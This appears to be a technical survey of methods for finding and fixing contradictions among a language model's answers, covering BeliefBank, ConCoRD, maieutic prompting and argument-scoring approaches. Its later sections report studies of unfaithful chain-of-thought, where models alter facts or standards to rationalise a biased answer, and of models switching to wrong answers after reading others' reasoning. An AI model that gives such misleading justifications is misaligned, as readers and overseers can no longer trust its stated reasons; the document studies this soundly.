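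The solver uses implications to decide which of two contradictory "yes" answers is wrong, because the contradiction alone doesn't show this. In the pine example, "tree" supports "plant". A true category usually implies many true properties that the model has also accepted, while a false "yes" such as "a poodle is a bathroom" is likely to have fewer answers supporting it.

A model that instead answered "no" too often would break few exclusion rules. The forward rules could still catch some of its errors, as they would when Macaw accepts that a sparrow is a bird but denies that it has feet.

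### How a rat became a cat

The solver also reversed correct answers. For example, Macaw answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such properties to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed Macaw's answer and a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline.

In an example with invented weights, reversing "a rat is not a cat" carries a penalty of 0.9 and also breaks the strong constraint, which adds 1.0. Five weak rules, each with a weight of 0.4, point towards a cat. Leaving the answer alone breaks all five, for a total penalty of 2.0, so the solver reverses the answer because 1.9 is lower. With four weak rules, the penalty for leaving it alone would be only 1.6, and the solver would not reverse it.

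Log-odds would not necessarily prevent this mistake. Rats and cats are both small mammals, so properties like a tail and whiskers tend to occur together, and five such properties are much weaker evidence than five independent clues. Making the constraint about felines hard would prevent the mistake, but hard constraints make things worse when a rule has exceptions.

Another weakness of the backward rules is that each lists only the animals somebody thought of. If the list of animals with tails omits one, the rule counts against the correct answers about that animal. Removing these rules would bring back blanket denial. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the solver is sensitive to both the number of constraints and their weights, even after automatic tuning.

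### Feeding earlier answers back to the model

The second part of BeliefBank tries to prevent contradictions before they enter the memory. For each new question, the program selects three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant and places them before the question. It chooses the beliefs that would conflict most strongly with a "yes" or a "no". For "Is a poodle an animal?", a "no" would conflict with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates. If there is no relevant belief, the program picks a random one about the same animal or plant.

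Feedback changes Macaw's answers by adding beliefs to the prompt, whereas the solver changes the stored verdicts afterwards. Adding random beliefs about the same entity raised F1 by more than 8 points but did not change consistency, while adding relevant beliefs raised both. Beliefs about other entities made no significant difference, so the extra text alone can't explain the gain.

It's less clear why feedback works, since the added beliefs are Macaw's own answers. Kassner and colleagues suggest that a reminder may direct the model's attention to important facts. It may also settle what a word means. For example, "A swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird.

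The same mechanism can spread errors. Macaw correctly answered that a poodle is a dog when asked without any context. But when the prompt included its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it denied that a poodle is a dog. A solver would treat these two wrong answers as supporting each other, although the first caused the second. The order of the questions can therefore affect which answers are wrong.

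The quality of the fed-back answers also matters. In a further test, Kassner and colleagues first collected Macaw's raw answers to all the questions, then asked every question again with context chosen from the whole collection. F1 was 74.5%, against 79.5% when the memory grew batch by batch. The growing memory had fewer answers to choose from at first, but Macaw had produced many of them with the help of feedback, so they were more often right.

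Combining the solver with feedback helped most in the early batches. After four batches, the combination had an F1 of 82.1, compared with 78.3 for the solver alone. By the end the difference was less than a point, probably because the solver had enough related answers to correct most of the errors that feedback would have prevented.

### Training the rules into the model

A solver has to run whenever the set of answers changes, and it doesn't correct the model's own errors. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari trained Macaw on the rules instead. Their method adds up the probabilities of every combination of answers that a rule allows, and adjusts the model to increase this total.

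The rule alone doesn't determine which answer the model should change. "If a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" allows three of the four combinations of truth values, including the one in which a daffodil is mortal but not a flower. The training therefore also includes known facts. Once "a daffodil is a flower" is given as true, only one combination remains. These facts replace the confidences used in BeliefBank, so the method needs labels.

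After training on facts about seven entities, the model reached an F1 of 0.96 on the other 85, compared with 0.81 for the original Macaw. Kassner and colleagues had measured 69.3% for the same size of Macaw, so the two results are not directly comparable.

LLaMa-2 70B, a much larger model than Macaw from 2023, also contradicts itself. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari report that the model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. It also accepted that an albatross is a virus.

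Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested similar rules on newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They checked whether each model's probabilities satisfied a rule better than random verdicts would. When the rule was that two categories exclude each other, such as mammal and reptile, the best model beat chance in only 68% of cases.

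Larger models did worse on simple implications. The share of cases in which Gemma 3 beat chance fell from 80% for the smallest version to 45% for the largest. The larger versions tended to give "a golden retriever is a dog" a higher probability than "a golden retriever is a mammal", although the first implies the second. A solver that based its penalties on these probabilities would assign a lower penalty to reversing the broader statement.

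Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the larger models worse reasoners overall. They measured next-word probabilities in models without chat training, not answers to yes/no questions, so their results don't show how often a current chatbot would call a pine a vertebrate.

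## What if nobody supplies the logical rules?

An entailment model can estimate the logical links between answers, so nobody has to write them down. BeliefBank's hand-collected rules cover only animals and plants, and questions about capital cities or photographs would need new ones. ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), the system that Mitchell and colleagues built in 2022, gets its links from an off-the-shelf entailment model instead. It improved the answers on all three of their tests, but more than a quarter of the changes that mattered were for the worse. (Maieutic prompting, another method from 2022, also uses an entailment model, but on explanations that the model generates itself.)

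### From answers to links

ConCoRD processes a batch of related questions in four steps:

1. The question-answering model proposes one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model rewrites each question and candidate as a statement. "Is a pigeon a living thing?" with the answer "yes" becomes "A pigeon is a living thing."
3. The entailment model reads the statements two at a time and estimates whether one implies the other, they contradict each other, they are equivalent or they are unrelated. ConCoRD keeps the most likely relation, but discards it if its probability is below a threshold, λ.
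4. A MaxSAT solver chooses the best combination of answers, with exactly one answer per question. For a yes/no question, it either keeps the model's answer or reverses it.

In the sparrow case, the entailment model would compare "a sparrow is a bird" with "a sparrow has feet" and should find that the first implies the second, without being given the rule that birds have feet. For a penguin, it would compare "a penguin is a bird" with "a penguin can fly". Because the statements name the animal, the entailment model could find that the first does not imply the second, whereas a rule that all birds can fly would make no exception for penguins.

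The drawback is the number of comparisons. BeliefBank has roughly 150 statements per animal or plant, which makes about 11,000 pairs for each one. To reduce that number, He and colleagues list the option of comparing each statement only with the few most similar to it.

The solver looks for the combination with the highest score. Every chosen answer with probability $p$ contributes its odds, and every violated relation with probability $q$ contributes $1-q$:

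$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{chosen answers}} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta} \prod_{\text{violated relations}} (1-q)^{1-\beta}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two models. At 1, ConCoRD ignores the relations, and at 0 it ignores the question-answering model's confidence. The solver's weights are the logarithms of these factors, so ConCoRD uses log-odds, whereas BeliefBank used raw confidences.

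### One capital for two countries

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that prefers Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The numbers here are invented. For Afghanistan, the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.6 and Kabul 0.4. For Georgia, it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and another city 0.1. The entailment model gives a probability of 0.9 that "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" contradicts "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".

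With β at 0.5, both exponents are 0.5, so each score is the square root of a simple product. The products rank the combinations in the same order as the scores:

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Odds of the answers | Factor for the contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Tbilisi | other city | 1.5 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.17 |
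| Kabul | other city | 0.67 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.07 |

ConCoRD therefore correctly changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. But if β is above about 0.74, the contradiction has too little weight, and the solver answers Tbilisi twice.

When there are two candidates, the odds also exaggerate the ratio between their probabilities. Tbilisi is 1.5 times as probable as Kabul, but its factor is 2.25 times as large. A β of 0.5 cancels this.

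Mitchell and colleagues chose β and λ by trying many values on labelled questions, so ConCoRD still needs some labels. The best β was 0.75 and 0.80 for two sizes of Macaw, 0.21 and 0.40 for two models that answer questions about images, and about 0.1 for a set of general factual questions. In a test on images, choosing β well mattered more than choosing λ well, because some values of β didn't work well with any λ, while almost any λ worked well with the right β.

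### Credit for true consequences

In the basic version of ConCoRD, an implication can count against the belief it starts from but never in its favour. Suppose that "a sparrow is a bird" implies ten other statements, each with probability 0.9, and that the model accepts eight of them and denies two. The implications leading to the eight accepted statements hold whether or not the belief is kept, so they make no difference. Keeping the belief violates the other two, which gives a factor of 0.1² = 0.01, leaving β aside. Rejecting the belief violates none, because an implication holds whenever its "if" part is false.

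Mitchell and colleagues added an *entailment correction* so that the solver doesn't reject a belief that fits everything else because of a few denied consequences, which may themselves be errors. An implication now gets a factor of 1 only if both of its statements are true. On the reading that fits their explanation, a violated implication still gets 0.1, and one whose "if" part is false gets the square root of 0.1, about 0.32. Rejecting "a sparrow is a bird" then has a factor of 0.32¹⁰, or about 0.00001, so the solver keeps the belief. If all the relations are equally strong, they favour keeping a belief as long as the model denies fewer than half of its consequences.

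The correction raised the larger Macaw's F1 on BeliefBank from 0.886 to 0.931. Most of the other gains were about a point or less, and in one of six configurations accuracy fell, from 0.810 to 0.804. The correction also risks reinforcing false beliefs, because a false belief can have many true consequences. "A rat is a cat" implies that a rat has a tail, fur and four legs, and the correction counts all three as evidence for it. BeliefBank's backward rules led to the same false belief in much the same way.

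### What ConCoRD gained

The last column gives the score for always picking the best of the candidates that ConCoRD had to choose from:

| Test | Model | Before | After | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank (F1) | Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | |
| | Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | |
| ConVQA (accuracy) | LXMERT | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.824 |
| | ViLT | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.882 |
| Natural Questions (F1 on shared words) | T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
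| | T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| | T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

Macaw-Large's raw answers had an F1 of 83.1% in the ConCoRD evaluation but only 69.3% when Kassner and colleagues tested the same size of Macaw. The two systems' final scores are therefore not comparable, and the BeliefBank result does not show that ConCoRD beats BeliefBank's own solver.

ConVQA contains several related questions about each image, such as what colour a horse is and whether it is brown. ConCoRD selected between the model's top two answers to each question. It achieved 30% of the possible gain for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT.

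On Natural Questions, ConCoRD compared a model's four candidate answers with a sentence from a passage known to contain the correct answer, rather than with each other, and treated that sentence as true. For example, a model named Canberra as Australia's first capital, and ConCoRD switched the answer to Melbourne based on a sentence that identified Melbourne as the first capital. The gains were under 0.02, but that is between 18% and 24% of the largest gain possible with those candidates, about the same share as for ViLT.

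Mitchell and colleagues also counted how often ConCoRD changed answers for better or worse. With Macaw-3B on BeliefBank, it corrected 723 wrong answers and made 277 correct ones wrong. It made 576 good changes and 238 bad ones with LXMERT, and 168 good and 69 bad with T5-3B. In all three cases, 71% or 72% of these changes were improvements, although the tests have little in common.

The example failures on images had different causes. In one, the correct answer, "sheet", was not among the top two candidates. In another, the rewriting step produced a faulty statement, so the entailment model missed the links that could have changed "background" to "buildings". A third was hardly a mistake, since ConCoRD chose "sky" and the answer key had "in sky". The most serious failure for deciding which answer is wrong occurred when the model was very confident of a wrong answer and ConCoRD changed a correct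 answer to agree with it.

### Estimated links against hand-written rules

The solver did better with estimated links than with hand-written rules. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated links with BeliefBank's rules, F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.862 for Macaw-Large and from 0.931 to 0.905 for Macaw-3B. This is surprising because Kassner and colleagues had used the same rules to infer much of the answer key, which should favour a solver that follows them.

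Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better here than sticking rigidly to connections specified in advance. I doubt that rigidity is the whole explanation, because the solver that used the hand-written rules still broke some of them. For Macaw-3B, it scored 0.936 on consistency with those rules, while ConCoRD, which got its links from the entailment model, scored 0.947.

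The number of links may matter more. The entailment model compares every pair of statements, so it can link "a poodle is a dog" directly to "a poodle is an animal". Hand-written rules may connect the two only through "a poodle is a mammal". A wrong answer about whether a poodle is a mammal could weaken that chain but not the direct link. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did test the two kinds of relation separately, with β and λ tuned again each time:

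| Model (BeliefBank F1) | Raw answers | Contradictions only | Implications only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.865 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Contradictions produced most of the improvement for the smaller Macaw model, and implications produced most of it for the larger one. With implications alone, the smaller model's F1 was slightly lower than that of its raw answers. On the other tests, using only one kind of relation worked nearly as well as using both.

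The choice of entailment model also matters. With Macaw-3B on BeliefBank, F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931 across three entailment models, so the best improved on the raw answers about twice as much as the worst. The entailment model that did worst on BeliefBank did best on Natural Questions. Mitchell and colleagues found no obvious reason why an entailment model suits one task and not another. Anyone who uses ConCoRD on a new kind of question therefore needs some labelled examples to choose one.

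### How well do newer models detect contradictions?

Newer language models can replace the entailment model, but how well they detect contradictions depends heavily on the task. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with contradictory statements about the positions of objects on a fictional map. The models could either infer how two objects were related or report that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of cases, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did so in 58% and 99%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five instruction-tuned open models detected none of the contradictions in a chain of premises, and even the best reasoning model detected fewer than 95%.

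Models may do better when their only task is to look for conflicts. On *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of detecting conflicts between instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9, where random guessing scores 49.4. They do badly when the conflict is in a long text. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given about 1,000 words with two conflicting answers to a question almost always gave one and did not mention the other. The prompt had asked for a name only, but models still missed most conflicts without that instruction. This is a reason to compare short statements in pairs, as ConCoRD does.

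Many of the contradictions that models report are false. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten open models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 families on judging whether contracts contradicted given statements. Their average precision on contradictions was between 12% and 29%, and their average recall was between 13% and 56%.

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared an entailment model with three language models on 2,035 scientific claims. For each claim, every model saw the same five sentences of evidence. The entailment model found 89% of the contradicted claims, but only 15% of the claims it marked as contradicted were correctly marked. The language model Qwen3 8B found 80% of the contradicted claims, and 77% of those it marked as contradicted were correctly marked.

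Much of the entailment model's poor precision came from the way the study combined its scores. The formula compared support with contradiction and ignored "neutral", so the verdict could depend on tiny probabilities. Among the misjudged claims that had insufficient evidence, 61.5% had a neutral probability above 90%. ConCoRD avoids this mistake because it ignores pairs whose most likely relation is "none".

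Other false contradictions are harder to filter out. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used a system built on GPT-4o to search Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other. Out of 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. All the systems they evaluated often confused different people or things with the same name. Their own system also flagged rounded numbers, facts from different dates, and statements about what two people believed. Two answers from a model can differ in any of these ways without either being wrong.

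An entailment model may also give a different probability of contradiction when two statements swap places, even though contradiction is symmetric. *RADAR* (2026) describes a defence against corrupted search results that takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities. For example, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. ConCoRD would discard a contradiction with that score on BeliefBank and ConVQA, where the best thresholds were between 0.77 and 0.87.

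*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Two models judged the relations between statements from a model's attempts at problems. Both had high precision on contradictions, and most of their errors were pairs wrongly labeled neutral. However, the reference verdicts came from GPT-4.1, so any mistakes the judges shared with it would have counted as correct.

### What a false contradiction does to a repair

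For a cautious repair, precision matters more than recall, because a missed contradiction leaves both answers unchanged, while a falsely detected one can make the solver reverse a correct answer.

An entailment model can detect a contradiction that doesn't exist when two places share a name. Suppose a model correctly accepts that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia (the country), with probability 0.95, and that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia (the US state), with probability 0.8. The statements don't specify which Georgia they mean, and the entailment model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a contradiction. With β at 0.5, the product is 19 × 4 × 0.1 = 7.6 for keeping both answers and 19 for reversing the answer about Atlanta. The second product is larger, so the solver reverses a correct answer.

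With β at 0.75, the value that suited Macaw-Large, one false contradiction of this strength would not reverse the answer about Atlanta, but two would if the conflicting answers were strong enough not to be reversed themselves. False contradictions may well come in groups, because the same ambiguous name can appear in many statements.

Real contradictions are rare among the thousands of pairs, so even a fairly good detector flags mostly false ones. Suppose 1% of 11,000 pairs are contradictory, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It then flags 99 real contradictions and about 545 false ones, for a precision of 15%. Raising λ helps only if the false contradictions tend to have lower probabilities than the real ones.

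A solver weighs each contradiction against the answers involved. He et al. describe a cruder baseline that deletes every claim in any detected contradiction, so a single false detection between two correct claims removes both.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested another simple rule, which accepted a verdict of "support" or "contradict" only when the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". For Qwen3 8B, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The rule let either model block a verdict, even though when the entailment model disagreed with any of the three language models, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the entailment model in only 12% to 14%.

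The entailment model was still right in some cases where the other was wrong. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have raised the average F1 over the three verdicts from 0.794 to 0.834 for Qwen3, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

One way to limit the damage is to keep the uncertainty about the links. ConCoRD fixes the most likely relation for each pair before the solver starts. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) instead describes a sampling method for choosing the unstated premise of an argument. For each candidate premise, the method samples 100 possible sets of links, solves a MaxSAT problem for each set and averages the results. A repair procedure could do the same and reverse an answer only if most of the sampled sets favour the reversal.

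This would help most when the best solution is only slightly better than the next. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) gives an example with statements about the Netherlands. The most coherent set includes the false statement that The Hague is the capital, which fits well with the true statements that parliament and the prime minister are there. A set that correctly names Amsterdam is almost as coherent, and changing the strengths of the links can make it the most coherent.

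## Can a model's own explanations show which answer is wrong?

A model's explanations can help somewhat in deciding which of its answers is wrong, but models can also write convincing reasons for wrong answers. In 2022, Jung and colleagues introduced *maieutic prompting*, which used GPT-3's explanations to raise its accuracy on true/false questions by about 10 percentage points over other ways of prompting it. When researchers later tested a similar method on newer models, the models were usually less accurate when they weighed their own arguments than when they simply answered the question.

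ConCoRD needs a batch of related questions to compare, while maieutic prompting starts from a single statement and has the model produce the related statements itself.

### Reasons for "true" and reasons for "false"

One of Jung and colleagues' examples is the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. It is false, because Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. The method works as follows:

1. The program asks the model to explain why the claim is true, and also why it is false. It does this by having the model continue "True, because" and "False, because".
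2. It tests each explanation by asking the model whether the explanation is true and, separately, whether its negation is true.
3. If the model gives opposite verdicts on the two, the explanation is stable and that branch stops.
4. If the model gives the same verdict on both, the program asks it to justify the explanation as true and as false, and tests the new explanations in the same way.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program drops the branches that never reached a stable statement. It passes the rest to a weighted MaxSAT solver.

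The stability test guards well against a model's tendency to answer "yes". If a model answers "yes" to both "every starship captain appears in *Star Wars*" and "not every starship captain appears in *Star Wars*", its answers are unstable and the program counts neither. But the test can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. A model that answers "yes" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "no" to its negation would pass.

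### Weighing the explanations

Each stable explanation $E$ gets a *belief weight*, which compares how readily the model accepts $E$ with how readily it accepts the negation:

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True}\mid E)-p(\text{True}\mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True}\mid E)+p(\text{True}\mid \neg E)}$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for the explanation and 0.05 for its negation, the weight is 0.9. If it gives 0.9 for both, the weight is 0. The weight is negative when "true" gets a higher probability for the negation than for the explanation, and the solver then treats the negation as the belief.

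The *consistency weight* measures how strongly an explanation is tied to the verdict $A$ that it was meant to justify. It compares the probability of the model writing $E$ after that verdict on the statement $Q$ with the probability of it writing the same words after the opposite verdict:

$$w_{E,Q,A} = \frac{p(E\mid Q,A)}{p(E\mid Q,A)+p(E\mid Q,\neg A)}$$

A weight of 0.8 means the model is four times as likely to write the explanation for this verdict as for the other. An explanation that fits both verdicts equally well still gets 0.5, although it provides no evidence for either.

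The solver then assigns true or false to the claim and to every explanation so as to maximize the total weight of the constraints that hold:

$$\max \sum_{c} w_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \text{ holds}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it doesn't. Maximizing this total is the same as minimizing the weight of the broken constraints.

The claim about Kirk can illustrate this with invented weights. The explanation "Kirk is a *Star Trek* character" has a belief weight of 0.9 and counts against the claim with a weight of 0.8. A rival explanation, such as "Kirk fights alongside the Jedi", has a belief weight of 0.3 and counts for the claim with a weight of 0.6.

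| Verdict on the claim | Cheapest constraint to break | Weight lost |
|---|---|---|
| false | the belief that Kirk fights alongside the Jedi | 0.3 |
| true | the link from *Star Trek* to "not in *Star Wars*" | 0.8 |

The solver answers "false", which is correct. But if the model had written three rival explanations with these same weights, answering "false" would lose 0.9 and the solver would switch to "true", even if all three came from one confusion about science fiction films.

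The belief weights make this more likely. When the two probabilities add up to 1, the weight is $2p-1$, so a pure guess has a weight of 0. But like BeliefBank's raw confidences, the weights can't exceed 1, so three beliefs held with probability 0.7 outweigh one held with probability 0.99, with a total weight of 1.2 against 0.98.

The full version of the method replaces the consistency weights with an entailment model and gives each implication or contradiction that model finds a weight of 1. The conclusion about Kirk stays the same, because answering "true" now loses 0.9.

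Jung and colleagues used this method to judge single statements, but it could also be applied to two answers that already conflict. In the sparrow example, the program would prompt Macaw's successor to explain why "a sparrow has feet" is true and why it is false. A reason such as "sparrows perch on branches" would probably pass the stability test, and the solver could then weigh it against the answer that sparrows have no feet.

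### Results with GPT-3

Jung and colleagues tested maieutic prompting with text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, on the development sets of three collections of everyday knowledge questions. Guessing would get about half the answers right. On Com2Sense, maieutic prompting answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote on their answers. On CSQA 2.0, the figures were 69.5% and 60.8%. On CREAK, which consists of claims about particular people, places and things, maieutic prompting scored 85.2% and the best other prompting method scored 75.4%.

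They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed on Com2Sense:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% |
| Without justifying both sides | 68.4% |
| Without the entailment model | 65.6% |
| Explanations only one level deep | 61.3% |
| Self-consistency, for comparison | 61.4% |

The full method beat self-consistency by 11.1 points, and by 4.2 points when GPT-3 judged the links by itself. The other 6.9 points came from the entailment model, which learned from sentence pairs labelled by people, so most of the gain depended on something other than GPT-3's own explanations.

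Stopping after one level of explanations removed the advantage entirely. With only one level, an explanation that the model judges inconsistently can't lead to another that it judges consistently.

### True reasons for a wrong answer

Jung and colleagues also had people check the explanations that the solver had accepted as true for 50 questions the method answered wrongly. For 21 of these questions (42%), every accepted explanation was factually correct.

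In those 21 cases, looking up each accepted explanation in an encyclopedia would not have exposed the error, because the reasons were true but did not justify the verdict. For example, someone might argue that a rat is a cat because it has a tail. The mistake is in the step from the reason to the conclusion, which is harder to check than a plain fact because it usually depends on a premise the model never states.

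In the other 29 cases, at least one accepted explanation was not fully factual, so a fact check might have found a problem. It would not necessarily have identified the wrong answers, because a correct answer can also come with a false explanation. The method got all 50 of these questions wrong, and we would need to know how much more often factual explanations accompany correct answers than wrong ones before using them as a sign that an answer is correct.

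### Similar tests on newer models

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. The closest later test is in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). This method also has a model generate arguments for and against a claim, and then for and against each of those arguments. The model scores every argument between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is, and a fixed formula combines the scores. The method has no stability test and doesn't use a solver to determine which arguments are true.

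The formula first combines the supporting arguments into one number. For scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ it is

$$v_s = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots$$

The attacking arguments give $v_a$ in the same way. If the claim starts with a score of $v_0$, its final score is

$$\begin{cases} v_0 + (1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \end{cases}$$

One example is the claim that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, rejects the claim when asked directly. But when it writes arguments for and against the claim, the supporting argument gets a score of 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. These scores raise the claim from a neutral 0.5 to 0.575, so it counts as true.

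Freedman and colleagues ran two versions. In one, the claim starts at 0.5, so the arguments alone decide. In the other, it starts at the model's own confidence in the claim. On medical claims, GPT-4o had the following accuracy:

| Method | One level of arguments | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments alone decide | 74% | 76% |
| Arguments plus the model's confidence in the claim | 83% | 80% |
| Direct question | 85% | |

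The weaker models showed much the same pattern. Judging claims by the model's arguments was more accurate than asking the model directly in only one of 22 combinations of model and test with one level of arguments, and in two with two levels. Adding the model's confidence in the claim brought accuracy close to that of asking directly, and raised it above that for GPT-4o mini on a test of common misconceptions (81% against 78%).

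The comparison suggests that a stronger model already uses most of the information in its arguments when it answers directly. If so, writing the arguments down and scoring them separately adds little and introduces new errors. The comparison doesn't show that maieutic prompting would fail on these models, because Freedman and colleagues left out the method's stability test and entailment model.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several models. Small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, wrote the arguments, and GPT-4o mini scored them. Having GPT-4o mini also score the claim itself raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice, so much of the method's accuracy came from this direct score. With three small models writing two levels of arguments, the method was 3.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini's own answers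 on the test of misconceptions and 1 point more accurate on questions that take several steps. It was 2.7 points less accurate on medical claims, perhaps because the small models have less medical knowledge.

Adding a second level of arguments lowered accuracy by about 1 point when the arguments alone decided the outcome and raised it by about 1 point otherwise. Ng and colleagues also tried merging similar arguments from different models, which should prevent the formula from counting the same argument twice, but this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

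Freedman and colleagues suggest that models may need special training to write and score arguments well. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a system that trains both the model that writes the arguments and the one that scores them.

Explicit arguments make it easier for a person to correct a wrong answer. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, Mixtral's arguments led to the verdict "false" on a true claim, because an attacking argument with a score of 0.9 contained a fallacy. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". Somebody had to notice the fallacy first, but they could do so without knowing whether the claim was true.

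### Opposite questions, equally good reasons

Models can produce plausible reasoning for incompatible answers even when nobody asks them to argue both sides. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In each pair, one question asked whether X exceeds Y in some respect, such as size or release date, and the other asked whether Y exceeds X, so exactly one should get a "yes".

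They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. It also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of that kind, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that leaning.

| Model | Share of unfaithful pairs |
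|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

The reasoning models, the last three in the table, rarely did this. Their low rates partly reflect the strict conditions, which exclude occasional contradictions. More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning budget was raised from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information, it reasoned for longer and invented grounds for a "yes" or a "no".

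Arcuschin and colleagues describe two common reasoning errors. In one, the model changed the facts to suit its answer. For example, it might give different release dates for the same film in different answers. Maieutic prompting could catch this, since a model that gives two dates for a film may well fail the stability test on either date.

In the other, the model changed the standard of comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and gave as its reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 samples and to the second in 126 of 200, although the correct answer to the second is "yes".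 The stability test would probably not help here. As in the 21 wrong answers from GPT-3, the facts cited are true, and only the conclusion drawn in the second answer is wrong.

Rejecting whichever answer follows the model's leaning would nearly always be right in the unfaithful pairs, but only because the third condition selects for pairs where this works. The study doesn't show how well the rule would do on other contradictions.

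Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model's internal activity already contained part of the bias before the reasoning began. This suggests that some of the reasoning justifies an answer the model was already inclined to give, though they caution that different wordings might also make a model recall different facts.

### Judging by the quality of the argument

Comparing the quality of models' arguments may not show which answer is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the views of four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate both sides in front of a weaker model acting as judge. The debaters won more often when they defended their own view. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the arguments against the debater's own view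 as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

Scoring arguments for quality, as Freedman and colleagues do, could therefore favour the side the model doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues could not test whether the winning side was right, because their questions had no correct answers.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines how models respond to each other's reasoning on questions that have correct answers. In 487 cases from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, a model kept its answer after reconsidering it alone and after seeing only the answers of other models, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175, so reading the reasoning did slightly more harm than good in these cases.

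The same study gave GPT-4o a correct answer to start from and then presented a wrong one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without reasons, 78% when it came with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and 87% when it came with wrong reasoning specific to the question. These rates are much higher than one would expect in general, because the researchers had chosen questions on which models were easily swayed. The useful finding is that even irrelevant reasons made a wrong answer more convincing.

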